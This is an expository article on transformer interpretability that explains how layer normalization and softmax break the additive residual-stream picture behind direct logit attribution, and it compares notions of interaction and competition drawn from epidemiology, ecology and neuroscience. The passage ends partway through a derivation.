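# Softmax, layer normalization and attention as sources of interaction and competition in transformers

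## How a transformer adds up its parts, and where it stops adding

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Such a model takes a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In between, dozens of layers each produce a vector and add it to a running total, and the prediction depends on that total.

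Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, rely on this additive structure because they can study each term of a sum separately. But some steps in a transformer are not additive. Layer normalization divides the running total by a measure of its size. Attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, uses a function called softmax to divide a fixed amount of weight among positions. A final softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities. In each of these steps, the result for one item depends on the other items, so the step may produce interaction, meaning a joint effect of two parts that differs from the sum of their separate effects. People often describe the same steps as places where parts of the network compete.

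### From one token to the next

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the full computation for the Llama family of models, whose design many later open models follow. At each position, the model looks up the token in a table to get its embedding, a vector with 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which later parts of the network add their outputs.

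The model then applies a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"), and both update the residual stream $x$ in the same way:

$$x \leftarrow x + F(\text{Norm}(x))$$

Here $F$ is the attention or MLP computation. In this arrangement, called pre-norm, $F$ takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, and its output is added to the unnormalized stream. The original transformer instead normalized the stream after every addition, which rescaled everything already in it. GPT-2 and later models moved the normalization in front of the layer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this change to more stable training at higher learning rates. As a side effect, the stream stays a plain sum.

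Two versions of normalization are in common use. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while Llama and Mistral use the simpler RMSNorm:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta \qquad\qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the $d$ entries of $x$ at that position, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned gain and bias, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero; it is $10^{-6}$ in the small models of *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026).

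An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head at position $q$ computes a query vector from its own position and a key vector from each position $s$ up to and including $q$. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, is the attention score of position $s$. The head then applies softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each result by their total:

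$$\text{softmax}(z)_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The outputs are positive and sum to one. In a head they are the attention weights $a_{q,s}$, and the head's output is a weighted sum of vectors that it computes from the positions it looks back on:

$$\text{head}_q=\sum_{s\le q}a_{q,s}\,W_O W_V\,\tilde{x}_s$$

where $\tilde{x}_s$ is the normalized stream at position $s$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices.

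Two properties of softmax follow directly from its formula. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes nothing, because each exponential picks up the factor $e^c$, the total picks it up too, and it cancels. And the ratio of two outputs depends only on their own two scores:

$$\frac{\text{softmax}(z)_i}{\text{softmax}(z)_k}=e^{z_i-z_k}$$

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the last score rises from 0 to 3, the first two shares fall to about 24% and 9%, but the first is still about 2.7 times the second.

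The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the normalized stream by a matrix to get the inputs to its neurons, usually three or four times as many as the stream has entries. It then applies a nonlinear activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the neuron's activation.

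After the last layer, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called a logit, and a softmax over all the logits turns them into probabilities. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Sampling usually also uses a temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, and a top-p rule, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach some share of the probability, such as 90%. The model adds the new token to the text and repeats the process at the next position.

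### The logit as a sum of contributions

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made the additive view of this computation standard in interpretability. They described the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. They also showed that the heads in an attention layer add to the stream independently. Engineers usually write the layer as one operation that joins the results of all heads into one vector and multiplies it by a single matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives exactly the same output.

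The division can go as fine as one likes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use the word component for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a whole attention layer, a single head, an MLP layer or one of its neurons, and they count the embedding as well. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at some position, the final residual vector there is

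$$r=\sum_i c_i$$

An output stays in this sum permanently, and a later component can offset it only by adding something opposed to it. Sun and colleagues found an extreme case in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLP layers separately. Block 4 adds enormous values to a few entries of the stream at certain positions, and block 62 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

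To get from $r$ to a logit, take RMSNorm and write $s(r)$ for its divisor, the square root in the formula above. With $w_t$ for the unembedding row of token $t$, the logit is

$$z_t=\frac{(\gamma\odot w_t)\cdot r}{s(r)}=\sum_i\frac{(\gamma\odot w_t)\cdot c_i}{s(r)}$$

Each term on the right belongs to one component. Elhage and colleagues point out that LayerNorm's steps of subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gain and adding the bias are fixed operations that one can fold into the neighbouring weights, so that only the division remains. The bias then adds to each logit a constant that belongs to no component.

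Direct logit attribution credits each component with its term in this sum, which is the change its output would make to the logit if the normalization divisor stayed the same. The terms add up exactly to the logit the model computed, because $s(r)$ is a fixed number once the model has run. But a term only approximates what would change without the component, because $s(r)$ depends on $r$ and so on every component. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, explicitly treat the divisor as fixed at its value in the forward pass, which makes the final normalization linear.

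Suppose, for example, that the residual stream has only two entries and the gain is 1. The embedding supplies $(0, 1)$, an attention head adds $(3, 2)$ and an MLP layer adds $(-2, 4)$. The sum is $(1, 7)$, and its root mean square is 5. After division by this value, a token with unembedding row $(5, 0)$ receives 0 from the embedding, $+3$ from the head and $-2$ from the MLP layer, so its logit is $+1$.

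Many researchers center the logits first, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Without centering, a component that raised every logit by 5 would look important even though it didn't change any probabilities. Rushing and Nanda shift the logits so that they average zero over the vocabulary. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, get the same effect by subtracting the average unembedding row from the row of the token they study.

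Opposed contributions like those in the small example also occur in trained models. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, told it not to use the expected word, and applied direct logit attribution to that word. Among questions where the model would otherwise have given the word a probability of at least 0.8, the last MLP layer contributed $+9.7$ on average and the last attention layer $-1.2$ when the model followed the instruction. When it did not, the averages were $+12.4$ and $-0.8$. Rana describes the pull toward the natural answer and the instruction against it as competing pressures, but in the logit they are only a larger positive number and a smaller negative one, added together.

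Bruijns and colleagues used the method to find out which parts of a network do which job. They trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last token of a short string, depending on examples in the prompt. When one task dominated early training, the second attention layer contributed to the correct logit mainly on copy-first questions, and the second MLP layer mainly on copy-last questions. When both tasks were equally common throughout, the second attention layer contributed strongly to both. Ablations, which replace a component's output to see what changes, gave consistent results. In the networks where one task had dominated early training, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average cut accuracy on copy-first to about 2% and left copy-last at 99%.

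The two methods may not always agree this well. Direct logit attribution measures only a component's direct effect on the logits and leaves out what later layers do with its output. For heads in early layers, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks this omission as more serious than the treatment of the divisor.

A single head's output is also a sum, weighted by attention over positions, so once the attention weights are given, the head's contribution to the logit splits into one term for each position in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to measure how much each part of a prompt contributes through each head.

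### Models that do not simply add

Some recent large models no longer use a plain sum. In a standard stream, every layer's output enters with the same weight. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains that the stream grows as layers add to it, so the share of any one layer shrinks. The K3 model, which Kimi (2026) announced in July, therefore uses a scheme called Attention Residuals. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the full form, in which the input to a layer is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs, with weights from another softmax. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the scheme adds about 4% to training cost and 2% to inference cost, for a small but consistent improvement.

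*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel residual streams instead of one. At every layer, a matrix mixes the streams before the layer adds its output. The model computes this matrix partly from the streams' current contents.

In both designs a layer's input is still a weighted sum of earlier outputs, but the weights now depend on those outputs. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Most experiments on normalization and softmax in trained models use single-stream models such as GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Qwen, where the sum above holds as written.

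### Where the addition stops

A single-stream model divides the sum by the normalization divisor before every attention and MLP layer and again before the unembedding. It also applies a softmax to the attention scores inside each head and to the logits at the output. A common way to keep an explanation additive is to hold these steps fixed or leave them out. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on the prompt under study and trace effects only as far as the logits, before the output softmax.

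Interaction also arises outside these steps. The activation function in an MLP layer is nonlinear, so a neuron can respond to two inputs together in a way it doesn't respond to either one alone. The attention score is a product of a query and a key, so changing one alters the effect of changing the other, even before the softmax.

If the divisor stays fixed, the head in the small example adds $+3$ to the logit and the MLP layer adds $-2$, for a total of $+1$, and neither contribution depends on the other. The division and the two softmaxes may change that.

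## What counts as interaction, and what counts as competition

Many people would already call the opposed contributions of the head and the MLP layer competition, and some would call them interaction. People use both words for at least three relations. Two contributions to a sum are in opposition when they have opposite signs. One component depends on another when its output changes because it reads the other's output. Components interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

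### Opposition, dependence and interaction

To test for interaction between components A and B, a researcher needs four measurements of an outcome $f$, such as a logit: one with both components at work, one with each alone, and one with neither. The interaction contrast is

$$I=f(A\text{ and }B)-f(A\text{ only})-f(B\text{ only})+f(\text{neither})$$

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, explains the contrast $I$ as a difference between two differences. The effect of A is $f(A\text{ and }B)-f(B\text{ only})$ when B is present and $f(A\text{ only})-f(\text{neither})$ when B is absent, and $I$ is the first effect minus the second. Swapping A and B leaves $I$ unchanged, so $I$ cannot show which one acts on the other.

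The head and the MLP layer oppose each other. If each output stays the same when the other is missing, the logit is $+1$ with both, $+3$ with the head alone, $-2$ with the MLP layer alone and 0 with neither. The contrast is $1-3+2+0=0$.

As an example of dependence, suppose that A adds 4 to a logit and that B, in a later layer, adds 2 of its own plus half of whatever A added. Whether A and B interact depends on what the researcher varies. If the researcher switches A and B's own 2 on and off while B still receives A's output, the logit is 8 with both on, 6 with only A, 2 with only B's own 2, and 0 with neither, so the contrast (8 − 6 − 2 + 0) is zero. Ablating B entirely also removes its response to A, so the logit with only A on falls to 4. The contrast is then 2, which is the part of B's output that came from A. More generally, if the outputs add and no third component responds, the contrast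 from ablating A and B equals the change that A causes in B's contribution.

Interaction can also arise when neither component reads the other's output. If A adds 1, B adds 2 and a later step squares the total, the result is 9 with both components, 1 with only A, 4 with only B and 0 with neither. The contrast is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. A and B each add the same amount whether or not the other is present, so the interaction comes entirely from the squaring. Normalization and the two softmaxes could produce interaction in the same way.

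### Why the answer depends on the scale

In the squaring example, taking the square root of the outcome gives 3, 1, 2 and 0, with a contrast of zero. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. Ding simulates 1,000 observations of an outcome equal to $e^{x_1+x_2+\text{noise}}$. A linear regression on the raw outcome gave an interaction coefficient of about 7.4, larger than the coefficient of either variable alone. With the logarithm of the outcome, the interaction coefficient was about $-0.02$ and indistinguishable from zero.

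For two factors, A and B, that are each either present or absent, an increasing transformation can remove the interaction if each factor raises the outcome both with and without the other. "Neither" then has the lowest value and "both" the highest. We can assign 0 to "neither", positive values $a$ and $b$ to "A only" and "B only" in the same order as their measurements, and $a+b$ to "both". These values are additive and keep the order of the four outcomes, so an increasing transformation can produce them. With more than two levels, or with measurements on many prompts, one transformation has to fit many such comparisons at once, and there may be none that does.

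No increasing transformation can remove a crossover interaction. Suppose the outcome is 2 with neither component, 5 with A only, 7 with B only and 6 with both. A raises the outcome by 3 when B is absent and lowers it by 1 when B is present. On a logarithmic scale, these effects become about $+0.92$ and $-0.15$. Additivity would require the two effects to be equal after the transformation, but for any increasing function $g$, $g(5)-g(2)$ is positive and $g(6)-g(7)$ is negative. Only one factor's effect has to change direction for this argument to hold. In this example, B raises the outcome whether or not A is present.

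Real crossovers are relatively rare. Berrington de González and Cox give one from the Million Women Study in the UK, on cancer of the womb lining and one type of hormone replacement therapy. Among women with a body mass index below 25, those who had used the therapy had 1.54 times the risk of those who never had. Among women with an index of 30 or more, users had 0.67 times the risk. An apparent reversal can also be noise. In another of their examples, smoking raised the odds ratio for oral cancer from 1 to 2.45 among Indian men who didn't chew tobacco, but among men who did, it fell from 9.27 to 8.53. The confidence intervals around the last two figures overlap almost completely, and Berrington de González and Cox recommend a formal test before treating such a reversal as real.

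*A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a limiting case called pure interaction, where a factor has an effect in one group but none in another. Changing the scale can't remove this interaction, because an effect of zero stays zero on any scale. Their example is a set of genetic variants that seem to affect lung cancer only in people who smoke.

Asbestos and smoking are the standard example of removable interaction, and three lung cancer data sets show how much its interpretation can vary. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (Thompson and Zhao, 2023) analyses one of them, a study of 17,800 asbestos workers and 73,763 other workers. The table gives risks relative to people with neither exposure, and the joint risk expected if the two effects added or multiplied.

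| Data as given by | Asbestos only | Smoking only | Both | Expected if effects add | Expected if effects multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berrington de González and Cox | 10.2 | 21.7 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 221.3 |
| VanderWeele and Knol | 6.1 | 8.6 | 40.9 | 13.7 | 52.6 |
| Thompson and Zhao | 4.8 | 10.7 | 53.3 | 14.5 | 51.8 |

In all three, the joint risk is above the additive expectation, although the excess was not statistically significant in the data from Berrington de González and Cox. The joint risk is far below the multiplicative expectation in those data, somewhat below it in VanderWeele and Knol's, and about equal to it in Thompson and Zhao's. So the same measurements can show a positive interaction on the additive scale and a negative one, or none, on the multiplicative scale.

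In fact, two factors that both have an effect must interact on at least one of these scales. Write $p_{11}$ for the risk with both, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ for the risks with one, and $p_{00}$ for the risk with neither. Additivity means $p_{11}=p_{10}+p_{01}-p_{00}$, and multiplicativity means $p_{11}\,p_{00}=p_{10}\,p_{01}$. Together they imply

$$(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})=0$$

so one of the factors must have no effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding interaction on some scale or other is of little interest, since it only means that both factors matter. A claim that two components of a network interact is equally weak unless it comes with a scale and a reason for choosing it.

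The reason may be practical. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The drug multiplies the chance by 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But 100 doses cure three more people in the first group and six more in the second, so a doctor with only 100 doses needs the additive scale to decide which group to treat.

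Psychologists have a different reason. They usually want to learn about a process they can't observe. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that a response probability is interesting only for what it reflects about some theoretical component, so researchers must specify how the two are related. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, likewise hold that a removable interaction allows no unambiguous conclusion about underlying processes. Rohrer and Arslan point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that the problem is worse on scales with a floor or a ceiling. A token's probability has both, so a component that raises it from 50% to 90% can add at most 5 points when another component has already brought it to 95%.

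Berrington de González and Cox advise against counting only crossover interactions, since this would overlook interactions that are important on the scale people care about. They also warn against pursuing additivity without regard for interpretability. Taking a cube root may remove an interaction, but few readers will know what the cube root means unless the outcome was a volume.

### Whether additivity can reveal a mechanism

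Epidemiologists have argued since the 1970s about whether one scale reflects biology better than others. Kenneth Rothman, whose textbooks shaped much of the debate, defined two causes as biologically independent when their effects on risk add up. Thompson and Zhao use this definition and say there is a consensus for it. In their data on asbestos workers, the contrast was about 438 deaths per 100,000 people, which they treat as biological interaction. Models that test for departures from multiplication showed none in the same data.

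The argument for additivity starts with how individuals respond to two exposures. A given person either falls ill or does not under each of the four combinations of exposures, so there are 16 possible response patterns. Howard and Webster (2012) explain in *Contrasting Theories of Interaction in Epidemiology and Toxicology* that in six of these patterns, each exposure has the same effect whether or not the other is present. If everyone in a population has one of these six patterns, the two effects on risk add up exactly. In a study without bias or confounding, a departure from additivity therefore means that some people respond to one exposure differently because of the other.

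A contrast of zero across a population does not rule out interactions in individuals. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence in epidemiology*, give the example of a population of two people. The first falls ill after either exposure or both, and the second only after both together. The risk is 0 with neither exposure, 50% with either one, and 100% with both, so the contrast is zero. The risks would be the same if the first person responded only to one exposure and the second only to the other. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in an average, and the same could happen when a researcher averages an ablation effect over many prompts.

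The first of these two people shows what the literature calls competitive action. Either exposure alone produces the outcome, so whichever comes second has no further effect. For this person, the contrast is $1-1-1+0=-1$. Pearce and Greenland note that the derivation of additivity works only if competitive action counts as a form of antagonism. This is a strange sort of antagonism, since both exposures produce the same result. Two components that can each produce the right answer alone would give the same negative contrast, though it might be more natural to call them redundant.

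Even a real departure from additivity is weak evidence of physical contact between causes. Pearce and Greenland describe someone who smoked at 18 to 20 and worked with asbestos at 45 to 65. The cancer may have required both exposures, although they were never in the body together. VanderWeele and Knol give a numerical example of a disease with two unconnected stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, another raises the chance of the second to 5%, and neither affects the other's stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The effects multiply exactly, and the additive contrast is positive at 0.04%. Neither exposure changes what the other does, but the numbers pass the strictest statistical test that VanderWeele and Knol discuss, which shows that some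 people would fall ill only with both exposures.

Toxicologists also object to the additive test with a thought experiment called the sham combination, which splits one dose of a poison into 0.4 and 0.6 units and treats them as two different agents. If the response is the square of the dose, the parts alone produce 0.16 and 0.36, but together they produce 1, about twice the sum, so by the additive test the poison interacts with itself. Howard and Webster report that toxicologists consider this conclusion absurd, and that for agents working in a similar way they use a baseline called concentration addition, which adds the doses, weighted by potency, before reading the response off the curve. In one experiment, eight estrogen-like chemicals at doses that did almost nothing alone had a joint effect about 20 times larger than the sum of their separate effects. Concentration addition predicted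 the joint effect accurately, so a toxicologist would see no interaction, while an epidemiologist using the additive test would see a strong one.

Howard and Webster say that neither definition is true or false and that the choice depends on which is useful, which seems right. Concentration addition resembles a transformer in that a nonlinear step acts on a sum of contributions. The additive contrast shows that removing one component changes how much another matters, but the toxicological baseline shows that a nonlinear response to a sum may be enough to produce this change.

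The consensus on additivity is also narrower than Thompson and Zhao suggest. The passage they quote is about public health and clinical decisions. It comes from the explanatory paper for the reporting guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*. The same paper says that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism. More generally, *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* argues that a statistical interaction has a mechanistic meaning only if the mathematical model it departs from has one.

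Unlike epidemiologists, interpretability researchers don't have to infer the mechanism from the contrast. They can ablate A and check directly whether B's output changes, and they can inspect the step that combines the two. They can then use the contrast just to measure how far two effects depart from additivity on a chosen scale.

### What other fields require of competition

The interaction contrast doesn't identify competition, because opposed contributions can have a contrast of zero, and redundant ones can have a negative contrast without conflicting. Several sciences have models of competition that specify more precisely which competitor loses what, and how.

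Ecologists say that two species compete when each reduces the other's growth, survival or reproduction. In exploitation competition, the species affect each other only through a resource that both use. For example, two kinds of algae that need dissolved silicate each take it out of the water, and if one can keep growing at a concentration too low for the other, the other dies out. In interference competition, individuals harm each other directly, as when one barnacle grows over another or pries it off the rock. A shared resource leads to competition only if it is scarce, so animals that breathe the same air rarely compete for oxygen.

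The classic Lotka–Volterra model describes the numbers $N_1$ and $N_2$ of two competing species:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt}=r_1N_1\left(1-\frac{N_1+\alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

with a matching equation for the other species. Here $r_1$ is the growth rate of species 1 at low numbers, $K_1$ is the number at which it levels off when alone, and $\alpha_{12}$ is how much one individual of species 2 holds it back, relative to one of its own kind. If both species level off at 100 when alone and both values of $\alpha$ are 0.5, they settle at about 67 each. Both have lost something and neither disappears. If both values are 1.5, one species drives out the other, and the starting numbers decide which. Competition and exclusion are therefore separate matters. The model also leaves open whether $\alpha$ stands for a shared resource or for direct harm, so a fit to population counts alone can't tell exploitation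 from interference.

Psychologists have compared similar possibilities in models of quick decisions, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. In an independent race, each option has its own counter, which collects evidence without affecting the other, and the first counter to reach a threshold determines the response. A drift-diffusion model instead keeps a single running total, the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other, and a response follows when this total reaches an upper or lower limit. If the evidence for both options increases by the same amount, an independent race ends sooner, but the average rate at which the difference grows in a drift-diffusion model does not change.

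Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The Time Course of Perceptual Choice*, proposed a model with mutual inhibition, which they call the leaky competing accumulator. Leaving out random noise, the activations $x_1$ and $x_2$ of two counters follow

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt}=I_1-kx_1-wx_2 \qquad\qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt}=I_2-kx_2-wx_1$$

where $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the incoming evidence, $k$ is the rate at which each counter leaks, and $w$ is the strength with which each suppresses the other. The model also keeps activations from falling below zero. Here a strong counter does actively weaken its rival.

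But this may not be visible in behavior. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{d(x_1-x_2)}{dt}=(I_1-I_2)+(w-k)(x_1-x_2)$$

When inhibition equals leak, the last term disappears, and the difference between the counters accumulates the difference in evidence, as in the drift-diffusion model. The sum $x_1+x_2$ moves toward a constant at the rate $k+w$. If $k$ and $w$ are large, the sum settles quickly, and from then on one counter reaches its threshold exactly when the difference reaches a corresponding limit. Bogacz and colleagues (2006) showed in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* that the two models then produce essentially the same choices at the same times, and that the independent race cannot be reduced to drift-diffusion in this way. If inhibition is stronger than leak, an early lead reinforces itself and early evidence counts for more, while if it is weaker, early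 evidence fades.

So choices and response times may not reveal mutual inhibition even in a model that has it built in. The epidemiologists have the same difficulty with mechanisms, and this is another reason to look inside a network before saying that one part suppresses another.

In neuroscience, *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) describes attention as biased competition. A neuron in the visual cortex responds to a limited region of what an animal sees, and that region may contain several objects. On this account, the objects compete for the neuron's response, and signals that depend on the current task bias the competition in favor of one. Recordings from monkeys support this. Researchers placed two stimuli in a single neuron's region, one that normally drove the neuron strongly and one that drove it weakly. When the monkey attended to the weak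 stimulus, the neuron responded less, although the strong stimulus was still there. Attention made much less difference when one of the stimuli lay outside the region. The suppression in this account is selective because only the unattended object loses influence.

Carandini and Heeger (2012), in *Normalization as a Canonical Neural Computation*, review evidence from many brain areas and species for a simpler operation, which divides each neuron's response by the pooled activity of a group:

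$$R_j=\gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n+\sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

$D_j$ is the input that drives neuron $j$, the sum runs over the whole group, and $\gamma$, $\sigma$ and $n$ are constants. With $\gamma=1$, $\sigma=1$ and $n=2$, a neuron with an input of 3 responds at 0.9 when no other neuron in the group receives input. If a second neuron receives an input of 4, the first neuron's response falls to about 0.35 and the second responds at about 0.62.

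When one neuron's input grows here, the other neurons' responses shrink. But the divisor is the same for every neuron in the group, including the one whose input has grown, so a third neuron would reduce both responses by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged. Division can make a weak response very small but not zero. Carandini and Heeger describe the group's response as resembling an average when the inputs have similar strength and as close to winner-take-all when one input is much stronger. They also discuss models in which attention multiplies the input from one object before the division. The multiplication creates the bias toward that object, and the division then reduces the responses of the rest of the group.

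### Four questions for each step

These models suggest four questions to put to normalization, the attention softmax and the output softmax.

The signs of two components' contributions to a logit can show whether the components oppose each other. The answer depends on the outcome being measured, because the contributions may have the same sign for one token and opposite signs for another.

*Does more for one mean less for another?* An increase in one party's input or output may reduce the share or the effect of the other. Adding contributions doesn't cause such a reduction, since the head's $+3$ remains $+3$ however negative the MLP layer's contribution becomes. Dividing by a common total can cause one, even when both parties push the output in the same direction. If the effect is on a measured outcome, the interaction contrast gives the size of the reduction, and whether there is a reduction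 may depend on the scale used to measure the outcome.

*Does one reduce the other's effect selectively?* A reduction is selective if it affects a particular rival and spares other parties, or at least the one that causes it. Mutual inhibition between two counters is selective, but dividing a whole group by one number is not. To test this, a researcher needs a third party for comparison, because with only two it can be hard to tell a targeted reduction from a general one.

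Cases also differ in whether one party ends up excluded. A party may lose some, nearly all or all of its effect. It can also be excluded without any earlier influence between the parties. In a race between independent counters, for example, one can lose even though its rival never slowed it down.

| Model | Different directions? | More for one, less for another? | Selective reduction? | Exclusion? |
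|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed terms in a sum | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent race | Yes | No | No | Yes, at the threshold |
| Accumulated difference | Yes | Yes, in the running total | No, all evidence keeps its weight | Yes, at the limit |
| Mutual inhibition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the threshold |
| Scarce shared resource | Not necessarily | Yes | Usually not | Sometimes |
| Direct interference | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
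| Division by pooled activity | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Only approximately |

The questions are not cumulative, since a "no" to the first can go with a "yes" to the second. In loose usage, a "yes" to the first question is enough to call something competition. Rana's competing pressures on a forbidden word are competition in this sense, and the phrase is fine as long as nobody concludes that one pressure weakens the other. Strict usage requires a "yes" to the third or the fourth. People are most likely to misunderstand each other about a step that gets a "yes" only to the second. An ecologist would call it competition if the parties depend on something scarce, while a psychologist who reserves the word for mutual inhibition would not.

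## How normalization makes each contribution depend on the others

In the small example, the divisor of 5 depends on the MLP layer's output as well as the head's. Without the MLP layer, the stream is $(3, 3)$, its root mean square is 3, and the head's term rises from $+3$ to $+5$. With the MLP layer but not the head, the logit is about $-2.6$, and with neither it is 0. The interaction contrast, which was zero with a fixed divisor, is now $1-5-(-2.6)+0$, or about $-1.4$, although the head and the MLP layer add the same outputs to the stream as before.

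### What stays nonlinear

The vector that enters a normalization step is the sum of all component outputs so far. Once we fold the fixed operations into the neighbouring weights, what remains of LayerNorm and RMSNorm alike is division by a number proportional to the length of that vector. Even subtracting the mean counts as a fixed operation, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Ignoring the tiny constant $\epsilon$, and taking $r$ as the stream after any subtraction of the mean,

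$$s(r)=\frac{\|r\|}{\sqrt d}\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|r\|^2=\sum_i\|c_i\|^2+2\sum_{i<j}c_i\cdot c_j$$

In the second formula, the divisor depends on the length of each component's output and on how closely each pair of outputs aligns in direction.

A simplified normalization divides a vector by its length, without the factor $\sqrt d$. If one component adds $(3,0)$ and another adds $(0,4)$, the sum $(3,4)$ has length 5, so the contributions become 0.6 and 0.8. If we remove the second component, the sum has length 3, and the first contribution rises to 1.0, although the first component's output hasn't changed. While both components are present, the ratio of their contributions stays at 3 to 4. For example, if further components doubled the length to 10, the contributions would shrink to 0.3 and 0.4.

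The interaction can also cross over. Suppose a token's logit is just the first entry of the normalized stream, and a component adds $(1,4)$.

| Rest of the stream | Logit without the component | Stream with it | Logit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | 1 | $(4,4)$ | 0.71 |
| $(0,3)$ | 0 | $(1,7)$ | 0.14 |

The same output lowers the logit in one case and raises it in the other, so no increasing transformation of the logit can make the effects additive. The component adds $+1$ to the first entry both times, but in the first case it also lengthens the stream from 3 to about 5.7, which lowers the logit by more than the added 1 raises it. Direct logit attribution would assign the component $+0.18$ in that case, even though removing it would raise the logit by 0.29.

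### Why a change along the stream has no effect

For a small change $\delta$ in the stream, the change in a token's logit $z$ is approximately

$$\Delta z\approx\frac{w\cdot\delta}{s}-z\,\frac{r\cdot\delta}{\|r\|^2}$$

where $w$ is the token's unembedding row with the gain included. The first term is the one that direct logit attribution counts. The second corrects for the new length, and it equals the existing logit times the proportion by which $\delta$ lengthens the stream. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, derive the same two terms. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, gives the derivative of the whole normalized vector, which for a gain of 1 is

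$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\frac{r}{s(r)}=\frac{\sqrt d}{\|r\|}\left(I-\hat r\hat r^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\hat r$ is $r$ divided by its length and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor in front shrinks every change as the stream grows. The bracket removes the part of the change along the existing stream and keeps the perpendicular part, which is why *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) describes RMSNorm as a radial filter.

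A change along the stream's direction has no effect on the normalized stream because it multiplies the numerator and the divisor by the same factor. For example, the stream $(3,4)$ has length 5, so its first entry is 0.6 after division by the length. Adding $(0.3,0.4)$ would raise that entry by 0.06 if the length stayed at 5, but the length grows to 5.5 and the entry stays at 0.6. Even doubling the stream to $(6,8)$ leaves the entry at 0.6. Adding the perpendicular vector $(0.4,-0.3)$ to $(3,4)$ raises the entry by about 0.08, although this vector is only as long as $(0.3,0.4)$.

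The bracket removes only one direction out of $d$. Everett measured the effect on rank, the number of independent directions that carry changes from the input to the output. In untrained networks with a stream of 256 entries, the rank fell by at most 0.4% of its full value, or about one direction in 256. The bracket would therefore remove little of a change in a random direction. But the outputs of trained components are not random, and some point largely along the existing stream.

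The derivative can mislead when changes are large. In the first row of the table above, it predicts no change at all, because the direct gain and the correction are both one third. Zhang and Lin run into this problem when they ask why a model gives up a correct answer after the prompt contradicts it. If the stream points straight at the correct token, adding a perpendicular vector for a rival token has no first-order effect on the correct logit. The exact calculation multiplies that logit by

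$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q^2}}$$

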